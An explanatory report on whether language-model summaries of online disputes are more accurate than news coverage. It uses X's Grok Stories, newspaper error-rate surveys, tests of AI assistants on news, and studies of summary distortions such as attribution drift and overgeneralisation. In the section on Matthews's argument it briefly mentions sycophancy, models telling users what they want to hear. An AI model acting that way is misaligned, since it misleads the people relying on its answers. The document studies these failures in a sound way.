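# Can language models summarise contested debates more accurately than the original press coverage, and how would one test it?

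## The claim and what it compares

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, can summarise long texts. Many people use them to summarise comment threads and social-media disputes in which hundreds or thousands of people take sides. Some people claim that these summaries describe a dispute more accurately than the news article written about it. No published study appears to make exactly that comparison, but one company has built a product on the idea.

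The product is Stories, a feature that the social network X launched on 3 May 2024. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote short summaries of news events from users' posts, without using the text of the articles. Big Technology's *Elon Musk's Plan For AI News* quotes emails in which Musk, who owns X, explained the plan to the journalist Alex Kantrowitz. "It's summarizing what people say on X," Musk wrote. He said that Grok sometimes worked through tens of thousands of posts for one summary, and that the goal was "maximally accurate and timely information, citing the most significant sources". Kantrowitz had written to him because Grok summarised a Time magazine story without linking to it. Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's X to Summarize News Events Using Grok AI* (2024) noted that at launch only paying subscribers could see the summaries, which cited no news outlets.

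X still offers the feature. In February 2025 the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) described a tab on X that carried Grok's summaries of trending topics and news. X now also supplies the summaries to outside developers, as a data feed of headlines that it calls "curated by Grok". Releasebot's *X Release Notes* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 X listed the feed as available to self-serve developers at a price of half a US cent per item. The method seems not to have changed much, since a sample item from X dated July 2026 still carries a notice that the story is "a summary of posts on X" and that Grok can make mistakes.

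People were summarising online debates with language models before Stories, without a dedicated product. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Summarizing Hacker News discussion themes with Claude and LLM*, described using Anthropic's model Claude to get quick summaries of long discussions on Hacker News, a technology forum. Other forum readers copy a whole page, the post and every comment, into a chat window. They ask for the author's argument, then for the support and objections, grouped by theme, and roughly how common each one is. They are therefore asking for a rough measurement of opinion as well as a summary. Unlike users of Stories, these readers have the entire thread in front of them and can check the summary against it.

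### What a model does with a thread

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the calculation. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then train it further to produce answers that people or other programs rate highly. To get a summary, a user puts the thread and an instruction into one sequence. Each token of the summary then depends on the instruction, the thread and the summary so far.

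Because the model writes new text instead of selecting passages, it can change how a view is worded or who it is attributed to. It also keeps drawing on patterns from its training, so a model trained on thousands of arguments about car-free streets may add a typical objection that nobody in the thread raised. The basic procedure doesn't check finished sentences against the thread or against outside facts. Many newer models draft and revise before they answer, and some search the web. Both can help, but the model revises by the same token-by-token process that produced the draft. When a discussion is too long for the model to process at once, somebody has to choose which posts to include, or have the model summarise batches and then summarise the summaries.

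### Five measures

In an invented example, a town council closes its high street to cars for a trial period. The local newspaper publishes a reporter's article based on interviews and council papers. Residents argue about the closure in a long forum thread, which a model summarises. The article and the summary are both *accounts* of the dispute, and the material each is based on is its *input*. All the numbers below are also invented.

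*Accuracy* is the share of an account's checkable claims that are true according to independent evidence. For example, the article's figure of 40 lost parking spaces can be checked against the council's plans. An opinion such as "The closure is an insult to shopkeepers" is not counted, but "A shopkeeper called the closure an insult" is, because it is a checkable claim about what someone said.

*Faithfulness* is the share of an account's claims that its input supports, whether or not the input is true. Suppose everyone in the thread believes that the trial ends in June, but the council's order gives September. If the summary gives June, that claim is faithful but inaccurate. "September" would have been accurate but unfaithful, even if the model had produced it by mistake.

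*Grounding* is the share of an account's claims for which it cites a supporting source. A sentence about blocked ambulances is grounded if it links to a comment in which a paramedic describes the problem, but not if it has no link or links to an unrelated comment.

*Coverage* is the share of the debate's distinct positions and arguments that the account reports. An account that reports six out of eight has a coverage of 75 per cent.

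*Balance* is how closely the space and treatment given to each position match a stated standard. Suppose 70 per cent of commenters oppose the closure, and the summary gives each side half its length. The summary is balanced if the standard is equal space, but it favours the supporters if the standard is each side's share of commenters. A standard based on a survey of the whole town might give yet another result.

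### Four claims in one

"The model describes the dispute better than the press" can mean any of four things:

1. The summary reports what the participants said more faithfully.
2. The summary is truer about the matter in dispute.
3. The summary is more balanced.
4. A reader can check the summary more easily.

Musk conflates the first two in his emails. Summarising what people post requires faithfulness to the posts, while "maximally accurate" is a promise about the world, and success at one does not guarantee the other. CJR judged that the Grok tab's summaries captured public sentiment on current events effectively, though it did not measure this. The tab also produced false stories, including that Narendra Modi had been ejected from India's government and that Iran had struck Tel Aviv with heavy missiles. These findings are compatible because a summary can faithfully relay a false rumour.

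Another difficulty with the claim about faithfulness is that the model and the reporter did not work from the same text. The reporter in the invented town may never have read the thread. If a test scores both accounts against the thread, the model is almost certain to score higher, which reveals little about the quality of the reporting.

Balance is distinct from both. An account can give every camp its due share of space and still be full of errors, or contain only true sentences that all help one side. There is some early evidence on Grok's balance, though it concerns the chatbot and not the news summaries. Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism put questions about the 2025 German election to Grok-2 and found the answers balanced on the whole, CJR reported. The answers mostly cited official websites or mainstream, nonpartisan news organisations. The finding therefore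 supports using a model that draws on the press, but doesn't show how a model would do with posts alone.

A Grok summary from November 2025, which X publishes as a sample for developers, bears on the claim about checking. It concerns Nebius Group, a company that sells computing power for AI. The summary gives the company's quarterly revenue as $214 million, describes a fall of over 30 per cent in its share price, and ends with the view of X users that the dip is a buying opportunity. Ten posts are attached, which is more raw material than most newspapers offer, since readers cannot usually see a reporter's notes. However, the posts are not linked to particular sentences. Someone who doubts the revenue figure has to open them one after another, and may learn only that another user also wrote $214 million. The company's accounts would settle the question. The posts are much better evidence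 of what users think, although ten posts cannot show how many users disagree.

Links also have to work. When CJR gave Grok-3 quotations from 200 news articles and asked for the originals, 102 of the citations led to error pages. CJR tested the chatbot in early 2025, and finding those articles is harder than attaching posts the system already holds.

### The case for the summary

Musk's argument is that Grok can draw on more people, and people closer to events, than a reporter can. A reporter on deadline may speak to six people, while Grok can process posts by thousands and revise its summary as more arrive. Musk has posted that X "is the best source of news" and that its users "are the media now". Kantrowitz, in Big Technology, wrote more cautiously that in a perfect world such a system would blend original sources with commentary, taking details from insiders, analysis from outsiders and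 reactions from everybody else. The insiders matter most for accuracy. In the invented town, a pharmacist who knows when the delivery lorries come can correct a neighbour's mistake within minutes, and the correction stays in the thread for the model to use.

A thread also has no length limit, so it can include minor objections that an editor would cut. This improves the model's source material more than its summary, because a short summary of a thousand people's views has to leave out nearly all of them. The Nebius summary is about 75 words long, shorter than almost any news article, and only its last ten or so words report the opinions of X users. The rest gives revenue, losses, a share price and an analysts' target, which users most likely passed on from the company, the markets or the press.

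The journalist Dylan Matthews makes a different argument in *Pro-social media*. Matthews starts from a dispute on X after an immigration agent killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok whether Good had been trying to run the agent over, and Grok answered that she had not, which displeased many of the conservatives in the thread. Matthews found that Claude, GPT and Gemini models gave similar answers. Matthews argues that social-media feeds show each user a different reality, whereas a model behaves much the same for everyone and can check facts at a scale no newsroom could manage. Matthews quotes the philosopher Dan Williams: "Whereas social media democratised information, LLMs technocratise it."

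That is nearly the reverse of Musk's reasoning, since Matthews trusts the model to restrain the crowd, while Musk trusts the crowd and wants the model to pass on its views. Matthews would welcome a summary that corrected its commenters, but it would score badly on faithfulness unless it kept the correction separate from the report of what they wrote. Agreement between models is also weak evidence of truth, since they learn from similar data and could share the same mistake. American network television news, Matthews's own comparison, once gave the country a shared picture of events that he describes as limited and slanted. He also worries about sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, which would undo the sameness his argument depends on.

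### The case for the reporter

The main argument against the claim is that reporters can gather and check information before they write. A reporter can ring the council for the text of the order, put a shopkeeper's figures to the councillor responsible, and find the bus passenger who never goes online. A model summarising a fixed set of posts can't make these enquiries. A newspaper that gets it wrong may also have to print a correction or face a libel suit, and an editor can dismiss a reporter who invents a quotation, whereas a commenter under a pseudonym risks little by being wrong. Readers also have long practice at discounting a newspaper's slant, but much less at spotting a false detail that reads as fluently as the rest of a summary.

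Critics of Stories made narrower versions of this point within days of the launch. The Decoder's *X's latest AI news is both ambitious and a recipe for chaos* warned of significant risks in relying on user comments alone. The technology site Gizmodo doubted that a system could accurately cite a news story it had never read, and pointed to a summary that turned a joke about a basketball player into a crime report. The doubt about citation seems right for claims about events, because a model without an article's text cannot check whether the article supports the claim. It applies less when the summary cites a post to show what the poster thinks.

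Danielle Coffey, who heads the News/Media Alliance, a trade body for publishers, objected on other grounds, namely copyright and money. She told Big Technology that courts tend to treat commentary as fair use, but that using only the commentary to summarise the original source was "a bit too cute by half". Her remark also bears on accuracy, because much of what users discuss on X began as somebody's reporting. In those cases the summary is a second-hand summary of the press, and its accuracy depends partly on the articles it is supposed to improve on.

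A forum's users may also not represent the public. In July 2025 Pew Research Center's *CEO of X steps down; platform's AI chatbot posts antisemitic messages* reported that 12 per cent of Americans say they regularly get news on X. The tab that CJR described drew on popular posts, which narrows the sample further. This objection is serious if the standard of balance is public opinion. It does not matter to a reader who only wants to know what was argued in one thread, and a single commenter with the right document can be correct about the facts however unusual the forum.

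A model's accuracy may depend partly on how soon it is asked about a dispute. In *Who gets Grokked the most?*, Mantzarlis (2026) reported that tens of thousands of X users a day ask Grok to check a post. Alexios Mantzarlis, who covers online deception for Indicator, strongly advises against doing this for breaking news, where Grok has confidently spread falsehoods about an attack at Bondi Beach and US strikes on Iran. Over large numbers of posts, though, he thinks Grok's verdicts may be right more often than wrong and may improve with time. He also found that Grok continues to rely on Reuters and Wikipedia, sources that Musk has disparaged. In the first hours of a dispute, a model has little but rumours to work with, but a week later it also has corrections and the newspapers' reporting.

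## Published error rates for newspapers and AI assistants

The case for reporters rests on their habit of checking claims before publication and correcting mistakes afterwards. Researchers have studied how often newspapers get things wrong since the 1930s, mostly by asking people who appear in news stories whether the stories are right. Journalists and fact-checkers now test AI assistants on news as well. The two groups of studies count different things, so their error rates can't simply be subtracted from each other.

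### Asking the people in the story

In 1936 Mitchell Charnley of the University of Minnesota cut 1,000 items out of three Minneapolis dailies and posted them to people named in the stories, asking them to mark any mistakes. He got 591 back, and 46 per cent of those contained at least one error. Mistakes reported in this way by people quoted or named in a story are called *source-perceived errors*.

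Other researchers copied the method because it is simple. Jonathan Stray, who writes about journalism and technology, reproduces a table of eight such surveys published up to 2005. The share of stories with an error ranges from 41 to 61 per cent. The later rates are mostly higher, perhaps partly because researchers widened the definition of an error. Charnley counted factual mistakes such as wrong names, dates and figures. In 1967 Fred Berry added "subjective" errors, meaning technically correct information that the source considers misleading.

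Scott Maier of the University of Oregon published the largest of these surveys in 2005. The researchers took stories from 14 US newspapers and sent each one, with a questionnaire, to one main source for that story. They sent out 4,800 stories and got 3,287 back. Sources reported an error of some kind in 61 per cent of the returned stories, and a factual error in 48 per cent. Nearly a third of the sources never replied, so the factual error rate for all 4,800 stories could be anywhere from about 33 per cent, if none of the unreturned stories contained a factual error, to about 64 per cent, if all of them did.

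Most of the errors were small. *News Accuracy in Switzerland and Italy* (Porlezza, Maier and Russ-Mohl, 2012) reports that the US sources rated factual errors 2.8 on average, on a scale from 1 (minor) to 7 (major). The most common factual complaint was misquotation, in 21 per cent of stories, followed by wrong headlines (15 per cent) and wrong numbers (13 per cent). The most common complaints about subjective errors were that the story left out essential information (28 per cent) or distorted a quotation (21 per cent). Misquotation matters more in an article about a dispute than the severity scores suggest, because the main purpose of such an article is to report what each side thinks.

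Porlezza and colleagues repeated the survey in 2008 with five regional newspapers in Switzerland and five in Italy, and sent out 1,000 stories in each country. Swiss sources found factual errors in 60 per cent of the stories they returned, and Italian sources in 52 per cent. Only 15 per cent of the Italians replied, so the researchers treat the Italian result as exploratory. They also caution against concluding that Swiss papers are worse than American ones. Swiss sources trusted their newspapers more and rated the errors as less serious, so they may have been more willing to report trivial errors.

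People quoted in a story have a stake in it, which makes them imperfect judges of its accuracy. William Blankenburg found in the late 1960s that sources were less critical of reporters they knew personally. In a 1982 study, William Tillinghast found that reporters often disputed the errors sources reported, and he concluded that much of the perceived error was a difference of opinion. Maier's sources rarely blamed themselves or each other, giving misinformation from a source as the cause in about 1 per cent of cases.

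The method can also miss errors. A shopkeeper quoted in the invented article about the high street can tell whether the paper got her takings right, but not whether it misquoted the councillor. She may also fail to notice a false claim that she supplied herself. German research reviewed by Porlezza and colleagues suggests that this kind of error is common. One study of news agencies found that most of the factual errors in their reports were already in the press releases they worked from. The agencies generally handled this material accurately, so in this report's terms they were faithful to an inaccurate input. Another German study found that newspapers passed on the mistakes in agency copy without correcting them.

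### How often newspapers correct their errors

Maier later compared the errors that sources reported with the corrections that newspapers printed, in a study whose results Slate described before they were published. He sent sources 3,600 stories from ten US newspapers, eight of which were also in his larger survey. About 69 per cent of the sources replied, reporting 2,615 factual errors in 1,220 stories. The newspapers had corrected 23 of those stories, or fewer than 2 per cent, and no paper had corrected more than 4.2 per cent.

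Newspapers rarely corrected mistakes even when sources asked them to. In Maier's study, 130 sources said they had requested a correction, and those requests produced only four. This weakens the argument that the threat of a printed correction keeps reporters accurate, at least for small errors. Newspapers probably give more attention to mistakes that might bring a libel suit, but Maier's figures do not separate those out.

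The number of corrections a newspaper prints is a poor guide to its accuracy. The New York Times published about one correction a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004. Slate's columnist thought the paper had made errors easier to report, by email and a free phone line, and was not necessarily making more of them. Similarly, a forum thread where many users correct each other may look less reliable than one where false claims go unanswered.

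All these US figures are about twenty years old and describe print newspapers, where at least two full-time editors traditionally read each story before publication. They might not hold for a local news site today.

### False balance

Source surveys barely measure whether an article treats the sides of a dispute fairly. The closest category is "missing information", and the researchers ask only one person per story, who may be on one side of the dispute. Researchers who study balance usually classify the articles themselves, against a standard they set in advance.

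The best-known work of this kind concerns *false balance*, where a journalist gives two positions similar weight although the evidence strongly favours one. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff's *Balance as Bias* (2004) examined 636 articles on global warming that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to warming and the view that natural variation explained it. Scientists had by then largely accepted the first view. The reporters had followed a professional norm of quoting both sides, and so misrepresented the evidence.

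Press coverage of climate science has since improved. Lucy McAllister and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, studied nearly 5,000 newspaper articles published in five countries between 2005 and 2019, and judged that about 90 per cent represented the science accurately. The 2004 result therefore shouldn't be used as evidence about climate reporting now. Neither study covers local politics or the other subjects that people argue about on forums.

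Climate change is also an unusually easy case, because the researchers could use a scientific consensus as their standard. A dispute over closing a high street mixes questions of fact and value. If ambulance records show no delays, an article that gives equal weight to claims of delay and no delay is falsely balanced. But records cannot settle whether the town should put pedestrians ahead of drivers, and equal space may be reasonable on that question. A model summarising a thread could present a refuted rumour as one of two respectable views, or treat the majority's values as facts.

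### Tests of AI assistants

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest tests of AI assistants on news. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions came from audience searches, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?" In each prompt, broadcasters asked the assistant to use their own material where possible, and those that normally block AI companies from their sites lifted the block for the test.

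For the study, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to these questions without knowing which assistant had written them. For each criterion, they could record no issues, some issues or significant issues. An accuracy issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The EBU reported at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31 per cent of answers, often because the cited source did not support the claim or no source was given. Accuracy, including that of quotations, was next at 20 per cent, and 14 per cent of answers lacked context that a non-expert would need.

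The headline rate combines quite different faults. Gemini had a significant issue in 76 per cent of its answers, about twice the rate of any other assistant. Sourcing accounted for nearly all of the gap, so readers would have struggled to check Gemini's claims. On the general question about factual accuracy, Gemini had the lowest rate of the four assistants, with significant issues in 94 of 675 answers (14 per cent). It did worse on direct quotations, with significant issues in a fifth of the answers that contained them.

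The results for individual questions are more relevant to disputes. Leaving sourcing aside, the journalists found significant issues in 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The rate was 40 per cent for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and 38 per cent for "Is climate change getting better?" The EBU suggests that such questions are hard because an answer has to separate fact from opinion and attribute each claim to the right person, which a summary of an argument must also do. The rate was also high, at 47 per cent, for a factual question about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which kept changing.

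The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison. Answers with a significant issue fell from 51 per cent of 362 to 37 per cent of 237. Significant accuracy issues fell from 31 to 25 per cent, a drop that could be chance in samples of this size. Problems with separating opinion from fact fell more clearly, from 12 to 3 per cent. Two changes in method complicate the comparison. The first round used paid versions of some assistants and the second used free ones, which probably made the second round's results look worse. The second round's questions were also fixed further in advance and so included fewer breaking stories, which probably made its results look better.

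The rate also varied between broadcasters. Journalists at the German broadcaster DW found significant issues in 53 per cent of answers and accuracy problems in 29 per cent. The assistants may have done worse on DW's questions, or DW's journalists may have been stricter.

These results are for models that are now old. At the time, the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Copilot and Perplexity did not offer a choice of model. OpenAI had moved ChatGPT to GPT-5 by the time the EBU published its report in October 2025, and both OpenAI and Google have released newer generations since.

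More recent tests give a better picture of current assistants, but none repeats the EBU's method. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from the UK fact-checking charity's benchmark. Its staff put the same questions to several leading models every day for ten weeks in 2026 and annotated the answers to 22 of the questions by hand. They scored factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility", which includes balance on contested subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. The most common weaknesses were out-of-date facts and rules for one part of the UK presented as if they applied everywhere. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report from October 2026 on what appears to be the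 same test, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

Asking a chatbot the same question daily shows whether its answers change. If it answers wrongly on Sunday and correctly on Monday, a tester who asks only once will record a failure or a success depending on the day. Summaries of a thread could vary in the same way.

A much larger audit, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, analysed 151,872 answers from seven AI services about the US midterm elections of November 2026 (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), citing an NPR story, reported that 13.9 per cent of the answers collected in October to questions about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9 per cent, the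 error could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated about one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Accuracy therefore varied much more between assistants than in the EBU study, where the four assistants were within a few points of each other. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the audit's findings.

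Another approach is to ask about claims already known to be false. In August 2026 the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, tested whether AI chatbots would repeat false stories spread by foreign governments. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that popular chatbots mostly rejected the stories. The AI summaries at the top of search results did so less often, but still more often than not.

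The result looks better than that of NewsGuard's audit a year earlier, but the audits differ in their questions and in the systems tested, so the change does not measure progress. In the earlier audit, France's Mistral gave false information 37 per cent of the time, the same rate as in 2024, according to Euronews (2025). Chatbots still fail on some stories of this kind. When NewsGuard asked in Mandarin how many Taiwanese people had signed a petition to impeach their president, DeepSeek cited Russian state media and repeated a false claim that over a third of the population had signed.

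Error rates can vary considerably with the language used. Euronews reported that the French newspaper Les Echos found Mistral's assistant repeated false information about France and the Macrons 58 per cent of the time in English but 31 per cent in French. Error rates also depend on how often a chatbot refuses to answer. A chatbot that stops refusing will usually make more errors per question asked, even if its knowledge has not got worse. The EBU cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots declined to answer 31 per cent of its questions in August 2024 and none a year later.

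### Why the two sets of rates cannot be compared

Maier's 48 per cent for newspapers and the EBU's 20 per cent for AI answers do not show that the assistants are more accurate, because the two figures cover different kinds of error. Maier's sources counted every factual error, including a wrong job title, while the EBU's figure covers only issues that could materially mislead.

The EBU's published counts allow a closer comparison with Maier's figure. Its journalists found a minor or significant issue with general factual accuracy in 1,304 of the 2,709 answers, which is also 48 per cent. The agreement is a coincidence, because the two figures cover different errors. Maier's includes misquotations and wrong headlines, for example, while the EBU scored quotations separately and chatbot answers have no headlines. But a reader who saw only the two percentages might conclude that newspapers and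 chatbots are equally accurate.

| Study | What the judges assessed | Judges | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maier, US newspapers | News story | A person named in it | Any factual error | 48% |
| Maier, US newspapers | News story | A person named in it | Any factual or subjective error | 61% |
| EBU, 2025 | AI answer | Broadcasters' journalists | Significant accuracy issue, including quotations | 20% |
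| EBU, 2025 | AI answer | Broadcasters' journalists | Any general accuracy issue | 48% |
| US election audit, 2026 | AI answer on how to vote | Researchers | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| US election audit, 2026 | AI answer on how to vote | Researchers | Error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |

Length distorts all of these rates, because a longer text has more chances to contain a mistake. Suppose the invented article on the high street makes 30 checkable claims, the model's summary makes 10, and each claim has an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrong. The article then has a 45 per cent chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98³⁰), and the summary has an 18 per cent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰). In a study that counted flawed texts, the reporter would appear more than twice as error-prone as the model, even though both have the same error rate per claim.

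The same reasoning makes the newspaper results less alarming. The figures in Slate work out at about one factual error per returned story. If, for illustration, a typical story made 40 checkable claims, about 97 per cent of them would be true.

The judges also had different interests. Maier's sources were assessing how a newspaper had portrayed them. The EBU's judges worked for the news organisations whose material the assistants were using, and the EBU is campaigning for publishers to have more control over that use. As precautions, the EBU hid the assistants' names, gave the journalists detailed guidance and had project teams check every significant issue. Even so, some of the faults the journalists recorded were fine distinctions. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected that ChatGPT had described a French politician as lacking "experience" when the source suggested a lack of "preparation".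 A politician quoted in a newspaper might well make the same complaint, but a general reader might not notice the difference.

The journalists rated only AI answers, so the study has no human baseline. The EBU acknowledges that all media organisations occasionally make the same type of error, but argues that they have robust processes for correcting them. Maier counted 23 corrections for 1,220 flawed stories, which casts doubt on that claim, although the count covers US newspapers two decades ago and not European broadcasters today. The simplest way to get a human baseline would have been to include some answers written by reporters and have the journalists rate them blind.

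The tasks also differed. A reporter has to gather information and usually publishes before anyone else has established the facts. The assistants could search for published journalism, and reporters had often already done that work. None of these tests involved summarising a discussion thread, so a low error rate would not show that a model could describe a dispute accurately from comments alone.

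A recent study of newspapers shows how strongly the method affects the measured error rate. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) used detection software to class about 9 per cent of newspaper articles as partly or wholly AI-generated. A desk check, which relies on available evidence instead of asking the people in the story, found unsupported claims in 5 per cent of the articles classed as human-written and 41 per cent of those classed as AI-written.

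Even so, fact-checking that does not rely on the people in the story can produce a similar error rate. Porlezza and colleagues report that researchers in Ireland in 2009 checked 54 newspaper items themselves and found at least one error in 29 of them (54 per cent), close to the rate in the source surveys. The sample is small, but it suggests that oversensitive sources do not fully explain the high rates in those surveys.

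Newspapers' own use of AI complicates any comparison between a model and the press. Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, used detection software to class about 9 per cent of newspaper articles as partly or wholly AI-generated. The software can misclassify articles, but some of the newspaper articles in a comparison may still have been written by a model, so a tester needs to establish how each one was written.

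## How language models distort a debate when they summarise it

Chatbots answering news questions often go wrong by citing the wrong source or an outdated one. A model summarising a thread already has its material. It tends instead to change who holds a view, how firmly they hold it or how many people share it, and seldom invents a person or a figure. Readers easily miss the changes because the altered sentence still sounds like something from the thread.

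### Opinions stated as facts

In the invented town, a shoe shop owner writes, "I think the closure is killing trade." The summary reads, "The closure is killing trade." The model has dropped "I think" and presented one shopkeeper's opinion as a fact about the high street. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos call this *attribution drift* in *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025).

The researchers tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents a user uploads. They used 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, nearly all news articles and legal papers. They asked five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to testimony in particular court cases, and varied how many documents the tools received. One of the three researchers then checked all 40 answers sentence by sentence.

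Twelve answers (30 per cent) contained something the documents did not support. Most of these errors were either attribution drift, where a view is no longer clearly tied to the person who holds it, or invented descriptions of sources. In one case of drift, a senator's opinion from a hearing became an undisputed statement about TikTok's dangers. Some answers used phrases like "is seen as" without saying who held the view. One invented description called an article "written for a general audience" when nothing in it indicated this. The few cruder errors included made-up quotations and an answer that presented the ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the cited document never mentioned.

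The 30 per cent figure comes from only 40 answers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 45 per cent. One person did all the checking, every document was about the same topic, and the tools date from mid-2025. The researchers did not put the questions to reporters, so there is no human rate for comparison. The study is better evidence of the kind of error to expect than of how often it happens.

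Language models probably distort debates partly because they compress them. To save space, a model can cut a phrase such as "according to the shop's owner" without changing the topic of the sentence. Hagar and colleagues add that models appear to treat all their input alike, giving a quoted worry the same standing as a court's finding.

To find attribution drift, a checker should mark every opinion and disputed fact in the summary, look up who in the thread holds it, and see whether the summary names or describes that person. Searching the thread for the summary's words will not reveal the drift, because the words are there. The drift also means the checker has to test the claim against sales figures instead of the owner's comment.

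### Narrow findings made broad

Suppose a café owner in the invented thread writes that two deliveries were late in March, and the summary reads "Deliveries are late". The summary leaves out the number, the month and the café, so the claim now seems to apply to every shop on the street, with no end date.

The best evidence on this error comes from science, where papers usually state exactly whom the researchers studied. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for summaries that turned a finding about particular patients into a statement about patients in general, changed the past tense to the present, or turned a description into a recommendation. One trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar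 better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group and left out the dose and the duration.

In the study, 20 of the 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion of this kind. So did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the abstracts and 31 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

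Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of full-length medical articles with expert-written summaries from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion (the chance that a summary contained one, divided by the chance that it did not) were nearly five times as high for the models as for the experts. This comparison covered GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, but not Claude, so the gap may be smaller for some models.

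Asking for accuracy led most models to draw more broad conclusions. When they were instructed not to introduce any inaccuracies, ChatGPT-4o's count of broad conclusions rose from 65 to 80 and DeepSeek's from 46 to 87, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction might work like telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they did not test this. They also suggest that one reason models tend to draw broad conclusions is that human raters may prefer confident, widely applicable answers during training.

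The method counts some fairly harmless changes as overgeneralisation. One study found that caffeinated coffee "did not" cause significantly more extra heartbeats, and a summary that changed this to "does not" was counted. The researchers also compared summaries with the original wording, without judging whether the evidence justified a broader claim.

Newer models make the same mistake. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined research reports written from web sources by seven AI systems, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5. The reports repeatedly restated a result from one setting as a general rule. One described a family of AI models as more efficient and easier to adapt than the alternatives, although the papers it cited showed such advantages only in particular comparisons.

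To find overgeneralised claims in a summary, a checker can underline the words in the input that limit each claim to particular people, places, times or quantities, then look for those limits in the summary. A short summary has to drop some of them, but an omission matters if a reader would then apply the claim to people or places it was never about.

### Jokes taken literally

After the basketball player Klay Thompson missed all ten of his shots in a game, fans joked that he was throwing "bricks", slang for badly missed shots. In April 2024, shortly before X launched Stories, Grok turned the jokes into a news item. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the item stated that Thompson had been accused of vandalising houses in Sacramento with bricks and that the authorities were investigating. The Decoder reported that Grok made up numerous details and that the story reached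 fifth place on X's trending list. Grok also treated as fact jokes that New York's mayor was sending police officers to "shoot" an earthquake.

Grok had little besides the posts to go on, and fans who already understand a joke don't explain it to each other. When dozens of people repeat the same joke, their posts can also look like separate eyewitness accounts. When Stories launched, Social Media Today warned that sarcasm could confuse its summaries in the same way.

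The bricks story is old, and one mistake does not give an error rate. Current models probably handle well-known slang much better, but local jokes may remain harder because few of them appear in training data. If a resident of the invented town writes "Brilliant, let's close the river next", a model could list closing the river among the residents' proposals.

A checker who only compares the summary with the thread could make the same mistake, because the proposal does appear there. The checker can usually learn more from the replies and from someone who knows the forum. Any startling event deserves suspicion if no post describes it first-hand.

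### Repetition counted as evidence

Suppose one resident posts that a road closure held up an ambulance, and 40 others repeat the story. A language model might summarise the thread as "Many residents report ambulance delays." But the thread contains only one original report, and it may be wrong.

Some summarisation systems are designed to treat repetition as a sign of importance. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes one that gives a claim higher priority when more documents contain it. This is a sensible way to leave out trivia. If 41 people mention an ambulance delay, it matters to the debate and belongs in the summary. But their number is evidence that the delay happened only if they found out about it independently. A general-purpose chatbot has no explicit rule like this, but a claim that fills much of its input will probably shape its output too. Newspapers have a similar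 weakness, as when German papers reprinted news agencies' mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues (2026), cited by Singha Roy and colleagues, found that a single misleading document could lead AI research agents to false conclusions.

A checker should trace the claim back to the earliest post and count the people who describe something they saw themselves. Identical figures, phrases or links suggest copying. In the ambulance example, an accurate sentence would be "One resident reported an ambulance delay, and many others repeated the story."

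### Framing carried over or lost

*Framing* is a choice of words or emphasis that suggests how to judge something. In the invented thread, opponents call the closure a "war on motorists" and supporters call it "giving the street back". If the model heads its summary "Residents respond to war on motorists", it repeats the opponents' frame without attributing it to them. The model can also make the opposite error and tone down what people wrote. If a parent writes that the street was "a death trap for children" and the summary reports that some residents "raised safety concerns", the summary keeps the topic but loses the strength of feeling.

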